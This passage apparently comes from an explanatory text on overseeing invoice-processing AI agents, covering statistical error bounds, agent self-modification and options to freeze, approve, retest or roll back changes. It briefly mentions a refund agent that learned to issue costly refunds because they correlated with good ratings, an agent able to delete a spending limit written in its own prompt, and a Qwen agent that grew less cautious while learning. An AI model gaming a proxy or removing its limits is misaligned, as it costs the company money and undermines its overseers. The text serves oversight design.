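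Suppose an agent has processed n invoices, a clerk has checked them all, and none contained an error. The true error rate may still be above zero. If the agent gets each invoice wrong with probability p, the chance of n correct invoices in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

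For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 clean invoices, the office can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%.

| To claim an error rate below | Clean invoices needed | Time at 50 invoices a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 6 working days |
| 0.25% | 1,200 | 24 working days |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 60 working days |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | over two years |

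A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the office would need about 4,700 invoices to make the same 0.1% claim. It can't restart the count after each error until it gets a clean run of 3,000. If the true error rate is 0.1%, each start has a 5% chance of producing such a run by luck, and ten starts have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Restarting makes sense only if someone has found and fixed the cause of the error.

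The calculation also assumes that the clerk notices every error. If she notices only a share r of them, the bound becomes 3/(n × r). For 3,000 invoices in which she found no errors, the bound on the error rate is 0.2% if r is 50%, and about 0.7% if r is 14%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. An office should estimate r by planting errors before it treats a long clean record as evidence.

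### When the record no longer applies

The 3/n bound applies to one unchanging agent doing one kind of work. If an agent adds a note after every tenth invoice, its 3,000 clean invoices were processed by 300 slightly different versions of it, and only the latest is still in use.

How much of the record still applies depends on what changed. If software shows the agent a new note only for one supplier's invoices, the record for the other suppliers still holds. A rewritten instruction can affect every invoice. A new model version can behave differently anywhere, so the bound no longer applies and the count has to start again. The old record may still give the office some reason to expect good work, but it doesn't support a particular error rate.

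A change in the mix of invoices can make the record weaker evidence of future accuracy, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose 2,900 of the 3,000 clean invoices came from regular suppliers and 100 from new ones. The bound on the error rate is 0.1% for all invoices but 3% for those from new suppliers. If the company then buys a competitor and new suppliers begin to send 30% of its invoices, the record no longer rules out an overall error rate of 0.9% (30% of 3%).

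An office can recover some of the lost evidence by running the changed agent on old invoices in a copy of the accounts. If 2,988 of 3,000 results are the same as before, a clerk has to check only the 12 that differ. The old invoices must stay out of the agent's memory, or it may look up the answers. The test can't show how the agent would handle a new kind of invoice or a supplier's reply to an email the agent has never sent.

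### Letting the process change itself

The manifesto by Calvanese and colleagues lists self-modification as one of four abilities that agents in business processes should have. It distinguishes adaptation, which deals with an unexpected problem in one case without changing the process, from evolution, which changes how the organisation handles all later cases. For example, if a supplier's portal is down, an agent might adapt by asking for the invoice by email. Making email the standard method for that supplier would be evolution.

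In the manifesto's account, an adaptation that keeps working should become a candidate for a permanent change, and a good permanent change makes further adaptations less necessary. A permanent change needs stronger evidence than an adaptation does, including a statistical check that the pattern isn't a coincidence and some way to tell causes from correlations. The refund agent shows why this is necessary. Refunds were correlated with good ratings, but making them standard would have cost the company money.

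Calvanese and colleagues leave the hardest questions open for research, including when an agent should return control to a person and how it can tell whether a change worked if nobody routinely checks the results. One of their suggestions is to keep people only as evaluators, even where agents do all the work. Agents that change linked processes can also interfere with each other. If the purchasing agent changes how it numbers contracts in the same week that the invoice agent changes how it looks them up, invoices may end up unmatched even if both changes are sensible. It is also unclear who is liable once an agent's behaviour has moved far from its original design.

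Other researchers are more willing to let agents make changes themselves. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) argues that agents should rewrite their own instructions using records of past work. Dumas and colleagues envisage systems that may discover, validate and apply improvements on their own, within limits set by managers. A simulation built from past records of the process could estimate a change's effect before the system applies it.

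The best reason to let agents adjust to changes without approval is that maintenance was a large part of the human work in robotic process automation (RPA). If a person has to approve every adjustment when a supplier's website changes, much of that work remains. Framed autonomy, applied to learning, lets an agent adjust within firm limits, so the errors it makes while learning may be only small and reversible.

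The argument works only if the agent cannot change the limits. An agent that is allowed to rewrite its own prompt can remove a spending limit written there, but not one that the payment software enforces. Even with enforced limits, an agent can learn to do harmful things that the rules allow, as the refund agent did. The manifesto and Dumas and colleagues' paper both set out a vision, and neither tests whether agents that change freely within limits do better than agents that don't.

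### Freezing, approving, retesting and rolling back

| Option | What people still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the agent | Repeat corrections and make improvements by hand | The agent keeps making the same mistakes |
| Approve each learned change | Read every proposed note, procedure or instruction | Reviewers may approve changes without reading them, and nobody can read changes to weights |
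| Retest after changes | Maintain a set of test cases and examine different results | Old cases don't cover new situations |
| Monitor and roll back | Check samples and restore an earlier version if necessary | Some damage happens before anyone notices |

Freezing an agent's memory, procedures and prompts may prevent less improvement than it seems. In Chen and colleagues' tests, agents got most of their improvement on facts and rules from keeping their files and history, without any updates to the other three. But a longer history can also change what an agent does, so to keep the agent strictly the same, an office would have to clear its history after each invoice and lose much of that benefit. Even an agent that stays the same needs new tests when the invoices change.

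Monitoring suits changes whose effects are easy to reverse. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 invoices a month, a bad update raises its error rate to 1%, and a clerk checks 50 of them at random. She will find an error about once every two months, by which time the agent will have made about 20. That many errors is tolerable if they are misfiled documents, but much less so if they are payments. Restoring the agent's memory from an earlier date won't recover the money, and it deletes every useful note the agent has added since. To keep those notes, someone has to find and remove only the bad one.

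Retesting is better suited to changes that affect every invoice. In Průcha and colleagues' invoice exercise, the agent cost about seven cents per invoice, so a test on 3,000 old invoices would cost about $210. That would be wasteful after every new note but cheap before switching to a new model version or a rewritten prompt. The tests should include requests the agent ought to refuse, since the Qwen agent in Shao and colleagues' experiment became much less cautious while learning to repair software.

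Approving the agent's notes and procedures may be worth the clerk's time even when checking each invoice is not. Under the asking rule, a $5 review that corrects 90% of errors is worthwhile for a single $20 mistake only if the chance of error is above 28%. A wrong rule that affects 48 invoices a year costs $960, so reviewing the rule is worthwhile if its chance of being wrong is above about 0.6% (5 ÷ (0.9 × 960)).

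There are also far fewer rules than invoices, which may help the clerk concentrate. A proposed rule is more like a plan than a single action, and Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than single actions. The prompt could show her the rule, the correction it came from and the invoices from last year that it would have changed. In the special order example, she would see that the agent wanted to move all of the supplier's invoices to contract B, and could limit the change to the invoice she had corrected.
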